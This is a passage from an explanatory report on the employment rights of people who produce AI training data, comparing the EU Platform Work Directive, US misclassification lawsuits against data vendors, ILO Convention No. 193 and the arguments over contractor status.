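| Reasons, contact person and review | Yes | Yes, with an exception for some business users |
| Private channel to other contributors | Yes | Yes |
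| Protection from retaliation for using these rights | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards against undue pressure from software | Yes | No |
| Consultation through workers' representatives | Yes | No |
| Minimum wage and paid leave under national law | Yes | Generally no |

The exception for business users comes from a separate EU regulation about traders who sell to consumers through online platforms. AI developers aren't consumers, so the exception probably doesn't affect people who work for them.

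Employment status matters more when a nurse tries to recover lost earnings. An employee with fixed hours who normally earned €300 a week and was wrongly suspended for three weeks could point to €900 in lost wages. A self-employed nurse would have to show that she would have received and accepted €900 of tasks, and the platform holds the records that could prove it. Courts must be able to order platforms to hand over such evidence.

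The right to reasons is also limited to decisions that software takes or supports. A contributor therefore has no right to reasons under that article if a client reads her answers and rejects them without using software, though she probably does if the client relied on a bot check.

### Lawsuits in the United States

American contributors have no equivalent federal presumption, and several have sued to establish that they are employees. California, where many vendors are based, comes closer, because its usual test treats a worker as an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent business doing the same kind of work. The second condition is hard to prove for a company whose business is producing data, unless it persuades a court that it only runs the software connecting contributors with clients.

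In May 2025 a contributor filed a proposed class action against Surge in California, alleging that it had misclassified workers as contractors and had not paid them for training. Scale had faced similar suits since December 2024, including a claim that it paid less than the minimum wage. Scale said it complied with the law, and the US Department of Labor dropped a separate investigation of Scale's pay practices in May 2025. Contributors have also sued Mercor over their classification. Mercor has publicly defended its model by saying that project work can pause or end at any time. It is unclear whether any of these suits has since produced a judgment or a final settlement, so they are better evidence of contributors' complaints than of the law.

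Classification affects whether contributors can claim pay for unpaid time. A contributor who is paid $20 an hour for five hours and spends another two on unpaid training and instructions earns $14.29 per hour worked. An employee in California could claim the difference between that and the minimum wage, but a contractor generally could not.

### The international convention

Contributors outside the EU may eventually benefit from a new treaty on platform work. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted Convention No. 193 on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Governments, employers and workers all vote at the ILO. RIPESS (2026), a network that promotes the social economy, reports that the American government voted against the convention and that Germany and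 the UK abstained.

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers online work and self-employed people, and Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the kinds of work the treaty addresses. The treaty is weaker than the Directive on the points that matter most here. It requires countries to ensure that workers are classified correctly but contains no presumption of employment. A suspended contributor can request an explanation and a review with "appropriate human involvement", but a human need not have made the original decision. Countries must also protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, which gives vendors a better argument for keeping their checks secret.

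The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and takes effect a year after the second ratification, so it can't be in force before June 2027. If Kenya ratified it, a contributor in Nairobi would have rights under Kenyan law against an American vendor, even if the United States had not ratified it. Those rights would be harder to enforce against a company with no office or assets in Kenya.

### The case for contracting and the case against

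Vendors have a good argument for using contractors when the work is brief and irregular. Putting each of HUMAINE's participants on a payroll for one short session could have cost more than their wages. Contributors can decline tasks, work for several vendors and keep another job. According to the Directive's recitals, most people in platform work have another source of income. A vendor that had to guarantee hours would probably hire fewer people, and people with unusual specialties might get no work.

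Critics reply that people labelled contractors are often employees in practice. Simet and Bacciarelli cite European Commission estimates that one in five platform workers in the EU is misclassified and that this costs public budgets up to €4 billion a year. These figures cover all platform work, so they don't show how common misclassification is among people who train AI. But an expert who must meet a target time while software records her screen is not running her own business in any ordinary sense.

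A company can employ people and still let them choose their hours, so flexibility alone doesn't settle the argument over contributors' status. The main difference between employment and contracting is who pays for sick days, notice and idle time. A minimum wage would do little for a doctor earning $85 an hour, though she might value notice before a project ends. Someone tagging videos for $16 an hour would gain from both the minimum wage and the notice.

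The presumption of employment also gives vendors a reason to supervise less, since target times and screen recordings are evidence of control. A vendor could instead use gold tasks to judge only the finished work, and let contributors work as they like. Many contributors would welcome that, but the vendor would find it harder to detect, for example, that a lawyer had used ChatGPT to write a rubric.
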